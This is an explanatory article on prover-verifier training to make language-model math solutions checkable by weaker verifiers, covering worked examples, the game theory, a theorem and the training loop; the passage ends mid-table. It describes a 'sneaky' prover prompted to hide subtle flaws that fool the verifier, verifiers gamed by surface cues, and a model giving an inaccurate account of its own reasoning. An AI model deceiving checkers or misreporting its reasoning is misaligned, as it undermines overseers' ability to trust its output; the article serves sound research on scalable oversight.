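# Training AI models to write solutions that weaker checkers can verify

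## Correct solutions that are hard to check

A model trained only to get the right answer can end up writing solutions that people struggle to check. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the central study in this area, from OpenAI, found this problem and tested prover-verifier training in response. This method teaches a model to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. One model, the prover, writes solutions, and a second, usually much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. The prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, while an adversarial version of the same prover is trained to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The study trained models of the GPT-4 family this way on grade-school mathematics, then had people grade the solutions under a time limit.

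### One problem, three solutions

A summary that OpenAI published with its study *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) contains this problem: Aliya is 3 years old. Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. How old is the father?

He is 45. The summary includes correct solutions and also wrong ones, which the prover wrote on purpose while training in its adversarial role. Stripped of their prose, they run like this:

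| | Correct solution | Wrong solution ending at 36 | Wrong solution ending at 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliya's age | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Shawna's age | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Father's age | 5 × 9 = 45 | 5 × 9 = 36 | 5 × 15 = 75 |

With the prose put back, all three solutions look much the same. Each restates part of the question, multiplies, and carries the result to the next line in the same patient classroom tone, so tone and layout won't help a hurried reader find the one wrong line.

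Some errors are harder to catch than others. Anyone who knows that five nines are 45 will catch the 36 without looking back at the question. The 75 is harder to catch because both of its multiplications are right. Shawna's line wrongly uses the father's 5, and a reader can find that mistake only by checking each step against the wording of the question. So a hurried reader needs steps small enough to check one at a time, each showing which part of the question it came from.

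With a problem this short, the reader could ignore the solution and do the sum herself, but the example stands in for cases where she can't. Kirchner and colleagues illustrate the worry with a sorting program. A very capable and poorly aligned system might write code that runs extremely fast and that nobody can follow. A reviewer couldn't check that code with a quick sum and would have to judge it by reading it.

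### Rewarding only the final answer

The written steps in these solutions are a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a language model produces before its answer. In a typical example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. It finds the third side with the Pythagorean theorem (25 + 144 = 169, so 13 cm), then adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Models write out steps like these when a user tells them to think step by step, or because their training rewarded it.

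The steps are there mainly because they help the model get the right answer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour) to write out a full solution before answering, and it solved 20.6% of the test problems. When they fine-tuned it to answer straight away, it solved 5.2%.

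Those test problems came from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues built at OpenAI and Kirchner and colleagues later used. People wrote the problems, along with solutions in ordinary prose. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain an error that breaks them, based on how often their workers agreed on the answers. The largest models of 2021 did badly on the set, but by 2024 Kirchner and colleagues called it relatively easy.

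GSM8K is convenient for training because every problem comes with a ground-truth label, an answer already known to be right. A simple program can grade a solution by comparing its final answer with the label. In the experiments, whether a solution counts as correct depends only on this comparison.

Under that definition, a solution can count as correct even if its reasoning is flawed. Suppose a model swaps the two relations in Shawna's problem, making her five times as old as Aliya and her father three times as old as she is. It gets 15 for Shawna and 3 × 15 = 45 for the father. Shawna's age and both relations are wrong, but the grading program passes the solution because the final answer is right. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that this happens with some solutions. The people who marked solutions for Kirchner and colleagues, however, had instructions to judge the whole solution, not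 just the answer. A careful person would reject the swapped version, and that would presumably be counted as a mistake, because the label depends only on the final answer. This should not happen often with problems this simple.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes many solutions to a problem, the grading program rewards those whose final answer matches the label, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make solutions like the rewarded ones more likely. After enough repetitions, the model gets many more answers right. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a clear derivation and a muddled one get the same reward if they reach the same answer.

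As a comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only for correctness, and it became very accurate. Its solutions also got longer because it began solving each question in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right number. Solving a problem twice presumably helps the model catch its own mistakes, but it doesn't help a reader with 45 seconds, which is what the human checkers had. They judged these solutions less accurately and more slowly.

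DeepSeek had a similar problem with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that reasoned well but wrote text that was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes the mixing to the multilingual text used to train the underlying model. Rewarding the model for right answers did not remove the habit. To fix these problems, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style and trained its next model on them first.

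Models that reason at length before answering are now usually trained this way. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) describes their training as reinforcement learning aimed largely at the final answer, with the reasoning text treated as a by-product to shorten or throw away.

### What legibility means

Kirchner and colleagues call a solution legible if its reader can understand it well enough to spot any error it might contain. They compare this to the requirement that courts publish written opinions so that outsiders can see whether a ruling is sound. In practice, they measured legibility by how accurately and quickly human checkers told correct solutions from incorrect ones, and they note that this is only one of many possible measures. When the reader is a model, they use a formal counterpart called checkability, which requires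 that the verifier accept the prover's correct solutions and that no comparable prover can get it to accept incorrect ones.

Legibility therefore depends on the reader as well as the text, since a proof that a mathematician can check may be too hard for everyone else to check. It also depends on the wrong solutions readers may see. If people readily accept the solution ending at 75, their acceptance of the one ending at 45 is weak evidence that it is correct, however clear it is.

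Researchers do not use the word "legibility" consistently, as Roytburg and colleagues point out, and its most common other meaning is readability. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call a text legible if a person can read and follow it. They score texts from 0 (gibberish, or the wrong language) to 4 (easy to follow throughout), and a text can score 4 even if its reasoning is confused or follows a wrong approach. This suits their purpose of noticing if models begin to reason in a private code. But by their definition, the Shawna solution ending at 75 is as legible as the correct one. Readability is necessary for legibility in Kirchner and colleagues' sense, but far from sufficient.

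Explainability differs from legibility. An explanation describes how the model actually reached its output, whether or not the output is right. A legible solution lets the reader verify the answer, even if it gives a false picture of what happened inside the model. Barez and colleagues cite an example from research on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model partly relied on something like a lookup table, matching the problem to "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. That is an inaccurate explanation of what the model did, but it is a legible solution, because a reader can check that 6 and 9 make 15, that 3, 5 and the carried 1 make 9, and that the answer is therefore 95.

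A complete printout of the weights in a large linear model would show exactly how it arrived at a prediction, but no person could use it to check whether the prediction is right. Fok and Weld (2023) give this example in *In Search of Verifiability*, which studies people making decisions with advice from an AI system. They argue that, for a single decision, an explanation is useful if it helps the person verify the answer, and that it matters little whether the explanation is faithful to the model's real process.

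Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 experimental comparisons from earlier studies. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the answer, for instance by drawing the path through a maze that the system claimed was solvable. In all five, the person and system together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people who saw only the system's recommendation and confidence also improved, so the gain can't be attributed to the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they did so when the studies' results were already available.

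This makes legibility the more useful property for deciding whether to accept an answer, but it is less useful for predicting what the model will do next. Fok and Weld allow that faithful explanations may help people understand a system better over time, and Barez and colleagues worry about written reasoning that leaves out what drove the answer, such as a hint slipped into the question. A model could write flawless, checkable solutions for reasons people would object to. Kirchner and colleagues hold that being correct matters more than being understood when the stakes are high. That seems right for a mathematics answer, but more doubtful for a system that acts on its own over weeks.

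Persuasiveness is the property most easily confused with legibility, because both lead readers to accept a solution. Readers accept a persuasive solution whether or not it is correct. Fok and Weld cite experiments in which people trusted a system's advice more when it came with an explanation, in one case regardless of how good the explanation was. Research gathered in *State over Tokens* (2025) similarly suggests that text imitating careful deliberation can give people unwarranted confidence. Interpretability researchers use a related term, plausibility, for how satisfied people are with an explanation. According to *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), Jacovi and Goldberg formally separated plausibility from faithfulness in 2020.

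An experimenter has to include wrong solutions to tell persuasiveness from legibility. A reader who accepts everything scores 100% when all the solutions are correct and 50% when half are wrong. Kirchner and colleagues used equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, partly so that a checker who simply believed the model would do no better than chance.

### A small model in place of a person

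To make solutions legible to people, Kirchner and colleagues train the prover with a small language model as the reader. They mention the more obvious option of training the prover on people's ratings, but say it has known limitations. They give three reasons for using the small model instead.

One reason to use models rather than people as the weaker checkers is scale. Developers already use models to judge other models' output, and a training run needs a score for every solution the prover writes, far more than any group of people could read. Another reason is experimental control. A researcher can pick a verifier trained with a hundredth or a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute (the computation spent on a model's initial training) and see how legibility changes with the gap, but cannot vary human ability in the same way. Finally, human feedback may run short for very advanced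 systems because people will find their work hard to judge. Solutions that less capable models can verify might then be somewhat easier for people to verify as well.

The arguments from scale and control would hold even if nothing the prover learned helped people. The hope about advanced systems connects the method to its purpose, and it rests on the inference that if a small model can check a solution, a person can too.

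Solutions that a small model can check may not be easy for people to check. A small model can process all of a long, repetitive solution, whereas a person with 45 seconds may not reach the end. The small model may also judge a solution without checking its steps. Cobbe and colleagues trained verifiers to pick the best of many solutions to the GSM8K problems, and found that a verifier much smaller than the model writing the solutions still worked remarkably well. They took this as a sign that the verifier often relied on rough cues rather than working through the steps. When a 6-billion-parameter verifier chose from more than 400 solutions per problem, results began to fall, which they attributed to the search finding wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. A prover trained to get high scores from such a verifier could easily learn to supply the rough cues, which would not help a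 person tell whether the answer is right.

The adversarial half of the training is meant to make that strategy fail by showing the verifier wrong solutions that carry the right cues. The study gives a fairly clean test of whether what the prover learns instead is useful to people, because no human rating of legibility enters the reward. If human checkers get better at judging the prover's solutions as training goes on, the improvement must have come through the small verifier model. Kirchner and colleagues found that human checkers did get better, and wrote that this transfer surprised them.

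## The prover-verifier game and what its theorem proves

According to the theorem, if the prover and verifier both play perfectly, the prover solves every problem, and the verifier accepts its solutions and rejects all wrong ones. But the theorem applies to an idealised game, and one step of its proof is hard to reconcile with a weak verifier.

### One question, one message

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game, adapting it from interactive proofs, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a trustworthy verifier with little computing power that the answer to a question is "yes". The verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it when the answer is "yes", and sound if no prover can convince it when the answer is "no".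 Anil and colleagues used neural networks for both parties to see whether training alone could produce a reliable way of checking.

In the game, the prover sends the verifier a single message about a yes/no question, and the verifier tries to answer correctly. The prover always argues for "yes", so it helps the verifier when the correct answer is "yes" and tries to mislead it when the correct answer is "no".

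In one test task, the verifier had to decide whether the small plus sign in a 10 by 10 pixel image was red or blue. It could see only part of the image, and the prover's message determined which part. After training, the prover sent the position of the blue plus if there was one. If there wasn't, it sent the position of the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier looked there and rejected the claim that the plus was blue.

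Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. On a measure of resistance to false claims that runs from 0 to 1, the frozen verifier scored 1.0, and 0.99 when they instead optimised the messages directly. A comparison verifier, trained with a prover that always argued for the right answer, scored 0, presumably because no message in its training had argued for a wrong one. Although these are the best results of four training runs on a toy task, they show the effect of training against an adversary. Both verifiers did well with a cooperative prover, but only the adversarially trained one had learned to check the messages.

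### Why the verifier commits first

A strategy in this game is a rule for every problem that might come up, and the outcome depends on who has to settle on a strategy first. It also depends on whether the players see the problem before they choose. Anil and colleagues worked through all eight combinations, looking at each one's equilibria, the pairs of strategies that neither side has a reason to leave. They fall into four groups:

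| Who chooses first | When the problem appears | Do the equilibria match complete and sound checking? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | After the verifier has chosen | Yes | Nothing |
| Both at once | After both have chosen | Only in part: other equilibria exist too | Coordination problem |
| Prover | After both have chosen | No | Flooding the zone |
| Any order | Before the verifier has chosen | No | Trivial verifier |

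The most obvious failure is a trivial verifier, which never learns to check anything. If the verifier knows the problem before it picks a rule, it can pick "always answer yes" or "always answer no", whichever is right for that problem.

Flooding the zone happens when the prover has to commit to a strategy first. Suppose the input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the correct answer is "yes" when the input is 1, and the verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover can either send the input or always send a blank. If it commits to sending the input, the verifier learns the answer and rejects every 0 with certainty. If it commits to blanks, the verifier can only guess, giving "yes" a probability of one half. The prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the verifier gives to "yes", which is infinite for a certain rejection and one bit for a guess. The prover therefore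 does best by sending blanks, which tell the verifier nothing.

The coordination problem arises when the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time. If the verifier ignores all messages, the prover gains nothing by sending useful ones, and if the messages are useless, the verifier is right to ignore them.

Making the verifier commit first avoids all of these. Game theorists call the result a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader chooses the strategy that is best for it given that the follower will see it and play the best reply. The verifier therefore needs a rule that still works after the prover has studied it.

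In some games of this kind, the prover leads instead of the verifier. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has the prover lead because its soundness argument builds the prover's opponent by playing the prover against itself, which is possible only once the prover's strategy is fixed.

### From yes/no questions to written solutions

A word problem has no "no" side for the prover to argue falsely, so Kirchner and colleagues create the adversarial cases by giving one prover two roles. Write h(x) for the solution that the helpful prover gives to problem x, and s(x) for the sneaky prover's. Let c(x, z) be 1 if solution z has the right final answer and 0 otherwise. The verifier gives each solution a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1, its convincingness. The two properties then become:

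- Completeness: for every problem x, c(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every problem x and every prover s′ of the same class as the helpful one, if c(x, s′(x)) = 0 then v(x, s′(x)) = 0.

Completeness here requires the prover to be right every time as well as convincing. Kim and Lee (2026) consider this combination unnatural and separate the two requirements in their own version, described in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Soundness covers only provers of the same class because Kirchner and colleagues want to know whether one system can trust another of a given size, architecture and training.

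The verifier does well if its scores match the truth on an even mixture of both roles' solutions:

verifier's utility = −½ × average of ℓ(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x))) − ½ × average of ℓ(v(x, s(x)), c(x, s(x)))

Here ℓ is a penalty that is zero when the score equals the truth and positive otherwise, and the averages run over problems. The prover's reward has the same shape:

prover's reward = ½ × average of r(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x))) + ½ × average of r(v(x, s(x)), 1 − c(x, s(x)))

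The second number inside r is 1 if the solution is role-aligned, meaning correct in the helpful role or incorrect in the sneaky role, and 0 if it isn't. The function r has to meet two conditions:

- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for any scores v₁ and v₂. Every role-aligned solution earns more than every misaligned one, so the helpful prover never gains by giving a wrong answer, however convincing.
- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂. Among role-aligned solutions, a more convincing one earns more.

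A reward of 1 + v for role-aligned solutions and 0 for all others would do. Clarity appears nowhere in it.

### The theorem and its proof

Kirchner and colleagues let the provers be any deterministic functions from problems to solutions. They assume that every problem has some chance of coming up and has at least one correct and one incorrect solution. Under these assumptions, they show in Theorem 1 that a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound if and only if they belong, together with some sneaky prover, to a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium.

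Suppose first that the verifier and the helpful prover are complete and sound, and let the sneaky prover write any wrong solution to each problem. The helpful prover is always correct and always scores 1, which is the maximum. The sneaky prover always scores 0. Another wrong solution would also score 0, because the verifier is sound, and a correct one would be misaligned and earn less. The verifier gives 1 to every correct solution it sees and 0 to every wrong one, so its loss is zero. None of the three can do better by changing, so they form an equilibrium.

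The other direction starts from an equilibrium and supposes that a property fails. If the helpful prover gets some problem wrong, it could earn more by replacing that solution with a correct one, whatever the scores. If its solution is correct but the verifier scores it below 1, the verifier's loss is positive. Kirchner and colleagues take it as known that the verifier's loss at equilibrium is zero, which rules this out, so completeness holds.

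Now suppose soundness fails, so that some wrong solution to some problem scores above 0. Because the verifier's loss is zero, the sneaky prover's current solution to that problem must have the correct score. If that solution is wrong, it scores 0, and the sneaky prover would earn more by switching to the wrong solution that scores above 0. If it is correct, it is misaligned, and switching would also earn more. Either way the sneaky prover has a reason to change, so this was not an equilibrium.

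This also explains why the prover can't satisfy the theorem with a password. A verifier that accepted any solution containing a certain phrase would be complete if the helpful prover used the phrase. But the sneaky prover would put the same phrase in a wrong solution.

### How clarity can appear without a reward for it

The earlier problem about Aliya, whose correct answer is 45, shows the theorem at work. Imagine a verifier that can check multiplications but can't tell whether a step matches the wording of the question, and suppose that only four solutions exist:

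| Solution | Working shown | Answer | What the verifier can check | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and correct | 3 × 3 = 9, 5 × 9 = 45 | 45 | Both multiplications are right | 1 |
| Opaque and correct | None | 45 | Nothing | 0 |
| Clear and wrong | 3 × 3 = 9, 5 × 9 = 36 | 36 | One multiplication is wrong | 0 |
| Opaque and wrong | None | 75 | Nothing | 0 |

The verifier cannot tell the two opaque solutions apart, so it has to give them the same score. A natural choice is ½, which is an accurate estimate if half of all opaque solutions are wrong. The helpful prover then writes the clear correct solution and scores 1, while the sneaky prover writes the opaque wrong one and scores ½. If the penalty is the squared error, the verifier loses 0 on the helpful prover's solution and ¼ on the sneaky prover's, for an average loss of ⅛.

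Lowering the opaque score to 0 removes that loss without adding another, because the helpful prover wasn't using the opaque solution. The best rule therefore accepts only the clear correct solution. It rejects a correct answer of 45 given without working, which completeness allows because it applies only to solutions the helpful prover actually writes. A helpful prover that used to give bare answers now has to show its steps to score above 0, even though its reward has no explicit term for showing steps.

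The order of play matters here too. If the verifier had learned from a prover that wrote opaque solutions in both roles, the best it could do would be to score them ½. If it also scored unfamiliar clear solutions ½ or less, neither side would gain by changing alone, so both would be stuck in the coordination problem.

Suppose we add a fifth solution, the earlier wrong one that reaches 75 through two correct multiplications (3 × 5 = 15, 5 × 15 = 75). This verifier can't distinguish it from the clear correct solution, so it must give both the same score, and soundness requires that score to be 0. The opaque solutions must still score 0 too. No correct solution can then score 1, so no rule is both complete and sound.

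The verifier can now do no better than guess. If its highest score for a correct solution is m, the sneaky prover can find a wrong solution that also scores m, so the average loss is at least ½ × ((1 − m)² + m²). The minimum of this bound is ¼, at m = ½. When the verifier attains this minimum and each role of the prover gives its best reply, the game is at a verifier-leading equilibrium that is neither complete nor sound. Theorem 1 doesn't hold for this verifier because its loss at equilibrium is not zero.

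### Unrestricted provers and exact equilibria

Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that real language models don't fit the theorem exactly, because they sample solutions at random and can produce only some of the possible functions from problems to solutions. The second limitation matters because the proof repeatedly changes the prover's solution to one problem while leaving its other solutions alone. A neural network can't do that, since changing its parameters affects many solutions at once, and here the same network plays both the helpful and sneaky provers. A sneaky prover might be able to fool the verifier on one problem but lose more on others by doing so. It would then have no incentive to change, and the verifier would still be unsound.

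Requiring a loss of exactly zero is demanding, because one badly graded problem is enough to break the equilibrium. If any loss is tolerated, a fault on one problem in a million barely affects the average, yet an adversary looks for just that sort of fault. Kirchner and colleagues require less in their experiments. The helpful prover should usually be right, and the verifier should usually accept its correct solutions and withstand a limited set of attacks.

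In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) studied the original yes/no game with a verifier that may randomise and make some errors. They call a way of checking valid if its error rates on "yes" and "no" questions add up to less than 1. In their example, the verifier must decide whether a number from 0 to 3 is odd. It always accepts the message "1", accepts "2" with probability 5/8 and "0" with probability 3/8, and never accepts "3". For even numbers the prover can send only "0" or "2". If the prover sends "1" for odd numbers and "0" for even ones, the checking is valid, because odd numbers always pass and even ones pass at most 5/8 of the time whatever the prover sends. But this is not an equilibrium, because the prover would do better by sending "2" for the number 2.

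So valid checking need not be an equilibrium once errors are allowed. Hammond and Adam-Day also argue that an equilibrium need not be valid, but their example has a mistake. Its prover sends "3" for the number 3, although it could send "1", which the verifier always accepts. They also point out that without tolerance for error, a one-message game can handle only problems in NP, those whose "yes" answers have a proof that a computer can check quickly. School arithmetic is well within that limit. Their protocol avoids both difficulties by allowing several messages and scoring both sides on their worst cases.

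Even where a good equilibrium exists, training may not find it. A leader has to anticipate how the follower will respond, and Hammond and Adam-Day note that calculating this exactly is intractable when the prover has many parameters. In their simulations, Anil and colleagues instead trained the two networks in alternation, aiming for an equilibrium of the game in which both choose at once. They then tested the frozen verifier to see whether they had reached a good equilibrium. For a toy version with inputs 0 and 1, they proved that ordinary training reaches the good outcome, but that it ends in uninformative messages if the prover leads. Kirchner and colleagues have no such guarantee for language models and aim for an approximate, local equilibrium.

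### A verifier that makes no mistakes

Much of the second half of the proof depends on the claim that the verifier's loss is zero at equilibrium, but Kirchner and colleagues don't derive it. Kim and Lee, who prove a similar theorem for models that rewrite another model's solutions, justify the claim by noting that the verifier can choose a perfect classifier, which has zero loss whatever the provers do.

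A perfect classifier would have to grade bare answers correctly, including "45" and "75" with no working, which for a word problem amounts to solving it. Yet Kirchner and colleagues assume elsewhere that their verifier can't solve the problems without a prover's help, even with unlimited data. On this reading, the proof excludes the weak verifier that motivates the method.

It also leaves out the reason for clarity, which is that the verifier's abilities are limited. In the example with four solutions, a perfect classifier would give the bare "45" a score of 1, and the helpful prover would earn its full reward without showing any steps. The result would be complete and sound, but it would be of no use to a reader.

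An assumption that Anil and colleagues state explicitly can repair the theorem. They assume that the verifier has at least one complete and sound rule available to it. A verifier that commits to such a rule has zero loss once the provers reply, so zero loss is achievable and the rest of the proof holds without a perfect classifier. This means every problem must have at least one correct solution that this particular verifier can tell apart from all the wrong ones. The example with four solutions meets the condition, but the example with five doesn't.

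The theorem shows that if a weak verifier has some reliable way of checking, the game's equilibria are the ones that use it. It gives no reason to think that the verifier has one, and whether it does will depend on the verifier and the subject. *Trust but Verify* (2026) had language models act as prover and verifier without further training. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-level questions, the verifier's verdicts fell to nearly chance level, which the paper attributes to the verifier's lack of knowledge. Nobody had trained that prover to write for that verifier, so there might still be a way of answering the questions that the verifier could check. In experiments by Kirchner and colleagues, training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, and they think verification may be fundamentally impossible for a model that weak.

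## How the training works, round by round

Kirchner and colleagues approximate the game's equilibrium by training the two models in turn. They first train a verifier on solutions that provers have already written, then hold it fixed while they train a prover against it. They use the wrong solutions that fool this verifier to help train the next one. Each cycle is a round, numbered from 0.

### Models and problems

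In the main run, the prover and verifier were both GPT-4-family models, and the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The study doesn't give their exact sizes. Both began with light fine-tuning on mathematical text, including human-written proofs and derivations. According to OpenAI, neither had extensive post-training, the later stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The fine-tuning text included some of GSM8K's training problems. Kirchner and colleagues believe this only made it easier for the helpful prover to get answers right, and they saw similar training behaviour when they started from models without the mathematical fine-tuning.

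GSM8K has 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems, according to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 synthetic problems from ChatGPT so they could study how the two models affect each other without running short of problems. They describe their method as similar to that of *TinyGSM* (2023), which gave a model an existing problem and asked for ten similar ones, each with a Python program that solves it step by step. Some synthetic problems may have wrong answers, but in a preliminary check, verifiers trained on synthetic problems did about as well on the test as verifiers trained on real ones.

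The researchers then randomly split the enlarged training set into two halves, one for training provers and one for training verifiers. If all of GSM8K's training problems were included, each half holds a little under 54,000 problems. The split ensures that the verifier never trains on the problems it will score during the prover's training. Otherwise, the verifier might score solutions using memorised answers, and training would give the prover less incentive to show steps that the verifier could check.

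The grading program uses SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, and its labels serve both the verifier's training and the prover's.

### What happens in one round

Someone reimplementing the procedure would do the following in each round:

1. Have the initial prover, and the prover from every earlier round, solve problems from the verifier's half. Grade each final answer.
2. Keep as many correct solutions as incorrect ones from each of these provers.
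3. Take a fresh copy of the initial verifier, train it to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, and freeze it.
4. Take a fresh copy of the initial prover.
5. For each problem in the prover's half, pick the helpful or the sneaky role at random, generate a batch of solutions in that role, and score them with the frozen verifier.
6. Convert the scores and labels into rewards and update the prover. Go back to step 5 until the stopping rule applies.
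7. Add this prover to the pool for the next round's step 1.

Steps 3 and 4 start from fresh copies, so both models return to their initial weights every round, and only the mixture of solutions that the verifier learns from changes between rounds. The prover at the end of round 5 is a copy of the initial prover after a single phase of reinforcement learning. It differs from the round 0 prover because it faced a verifier trained on more tricks. Resetting the weights also makes rounds easier to compare. If the sneaky prover takes longer to fool the verifier in round 3 than in round 1, the likely reason is that the verifier got better, since the prover started from the same weights in both rounds.

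Each verifier's training data includes solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds, because a fresh verifier can learn to detect the exploits that fooled its predecessors only if they appear in that data. The data also includes solutions from the initial prover, which contain the ordinary mistakes of a model that isn't trying to deceive the verifier. The number of solutions per problem and the amount of verifier training stay constant, so newer provers' solutions displace some of the older ones. For example, if there are 12 solutions per problem and every prover contributes an equal share, the initial prover supplies all 12 in round 0, 6 in round 1 and 4 in round 2.

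Kirchner and colleagues gave each earlier round an equal share, but they tuned the exact proportions. They did this with a verifier that had a thousandth of the prover's compute, looking for proportions that made the verifier's robustness rise from round to round, and reused the result for other verifier sizes. Any rise in robustness at that size is therefore partly due to the tuning. They did not choose the proportions by how well people could judge the solutions.

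For round 0, the initial prover sees two worked examples before each new problem, since a model without post-training needs to be shown the format. In one example, the arithmetic is correct, but a 30-year-old woman has a mother aged 126.5. A footnote in *TinyGSM* mentions that generated problems can be mathematically valid and still violate common sense.

### The verifier's loss

The verifier reads a problem x and a solution z and produces a score V(x, z). In the theorem the score lies between 0 and 1, but here it can be any real number, and only comparisons between solutions to the same problem train it. The loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking items from comparisons between pairs of them. If z₊ is a correct solution and z₋ an incorrect one, the loss is

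verifier's loss = average of −log σ(V(x, z₊) − V(x, z₋)) + λ × average of V(x, z)²

where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and λ is a small constant. The value σ(V(x, z₊) − V(x, z₋)) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct solution being the better of the two. When the correct solution scores 2 points higher, this probability is 0.88 and the first term is 0.13. When it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the first term is 2.13. Minimising the loss therefore pushes correct solutions up and incorrect ones down.

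Kirchner and colleagues print the first term without its minus sign, although they describe the whole expression as something to minimise. Minimising it as printed would train the verifier to score incorrect solutions above correct ones, because log σ is smallest when the correct solution scores far below the incorrect one. This must be a slip, since they write that the term maximises the likelihood of ranking correct solutions higher. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) includes the minus sign, defining the logistic loss as −ln σ(a). The plus sign on the λ term is correct.

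The paper's version of the formula also covers pairs with the same label, because it multiplies the difference in scores by the sign of the difference in correctness. That sign is zero when both solutions are correct or both are incorrect, so the pair adds a constant and the verifier learns nothing from it.

The first term depends only on differences, so scores of 12 and 10 give it the same value as scores of 1 and −1. Without the λ term, the scores for a problem could drift up or down together. The λ term pulls them back towards zero by penalising their average square, which is 122 for the first pair and 1 for the second. It also shrinks the gap between correct and incorrect solutions, because the penalty for 2 and −2 is four times that for 1 and −1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an option in TRL, an open-source library for training language models, that centres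 the scores without this effect by penalising only an average score different from zero.

The choice of a pairwise loss doesn't seem to matter much. In early experiments, Kirchner and colleagues found it interchangeable with cross-entropy, which compares each solution's score directly with its label, and they kept the pairwise loss for engineering reasons.

### One prover in two roles

The helpful and sneaky provers are the same network with different prompts. Both prompts present the task as helping a user learn grade-school mathematics, and ask for a detailed solution that explains every step, followed by the answer on its own line. The sneaky prompt adds a paragraph that switches on a "dishonest mode". In this mode, the model must include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid, and must not point the flaw out. The model is also told to expect negative feedback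 if the flaw is too obvious or the answer stays the same.

The model is prompted to write clearly in both roles, although the reward has no term for clarity. These instructions are only the starting point for reinforcement learning.

The sneaky role is difficult because the prover must know the correct answer, at least implicitly, to be reliably wrong, and the prompt doesn't include that answer. Kim and Lee's open-model variant removes this difficulty by giving the sneaky prover the correct answer.

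The prover writes by sampling discrete word-pieces one at a time. Gradients can't pass through that sampling, so the verifier's feedback can't be backpropagated to the prover. Kirchner and colleagues therefore train the prover with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO makes a solution more likely if its reward was higher than expected and less likely if it was lower, while limiting how much each update changes the model.

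The prover also receives a penalty proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much its probabilities for possible texts differ from those of the initial prover. Since the initial prover had learned from human derivations, the penalty should keep the writing somewhat closer to human style. It can't explain the difference between the helpful prover and the correctness-only prover, though, because Kirchner and colleagues used the same small coefficient for both.

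### Three ways to reward a solution

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards, which combine the verifier's score and the label in different ways.

The main run used **signed relative convincingness (SRC)**. For each batch of solutions that the prover wrote for one problem in one role, SRC subtracts the batch's average score from each solution's score. A solution above the average earns the difference if it is role-aligned and the negative of the difference if it isn't. A solution at or below the average earns −1, whether or not it is correct.

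**Correctness-gated convincingness (CGC)** gives a role-aligned solution its raw verifier score. Any other solution gets a fixed penalty, which Kirchner and colleagues set to −2 in their experiments so that it would be below almost all the verifier's scores.

In the method called **iterative Goodharting**, the prover's reward is the verifier's score alone, whether or not the solution is correct. The prover has no assigned role. The name refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A prover that trains for long enough on an imperfect verifier's score will find wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. The next verifier trains on these along with correct solutions.

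Suppose a prover writes four solutions to a problem, and only the first and third are correct. The verifier scores them 2, 1, −1 and −2. The average score is 0, so the relative scores equal the raw ones. The table gives the reward for each solution if the batch came from the helpful role and if it came from the sneaky role.

| Solution | Score | SRC, helpful | SRC, sneaky | CGC, helpful | CGC, sneaky | Score alone |
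|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 (wrong) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 (correct) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
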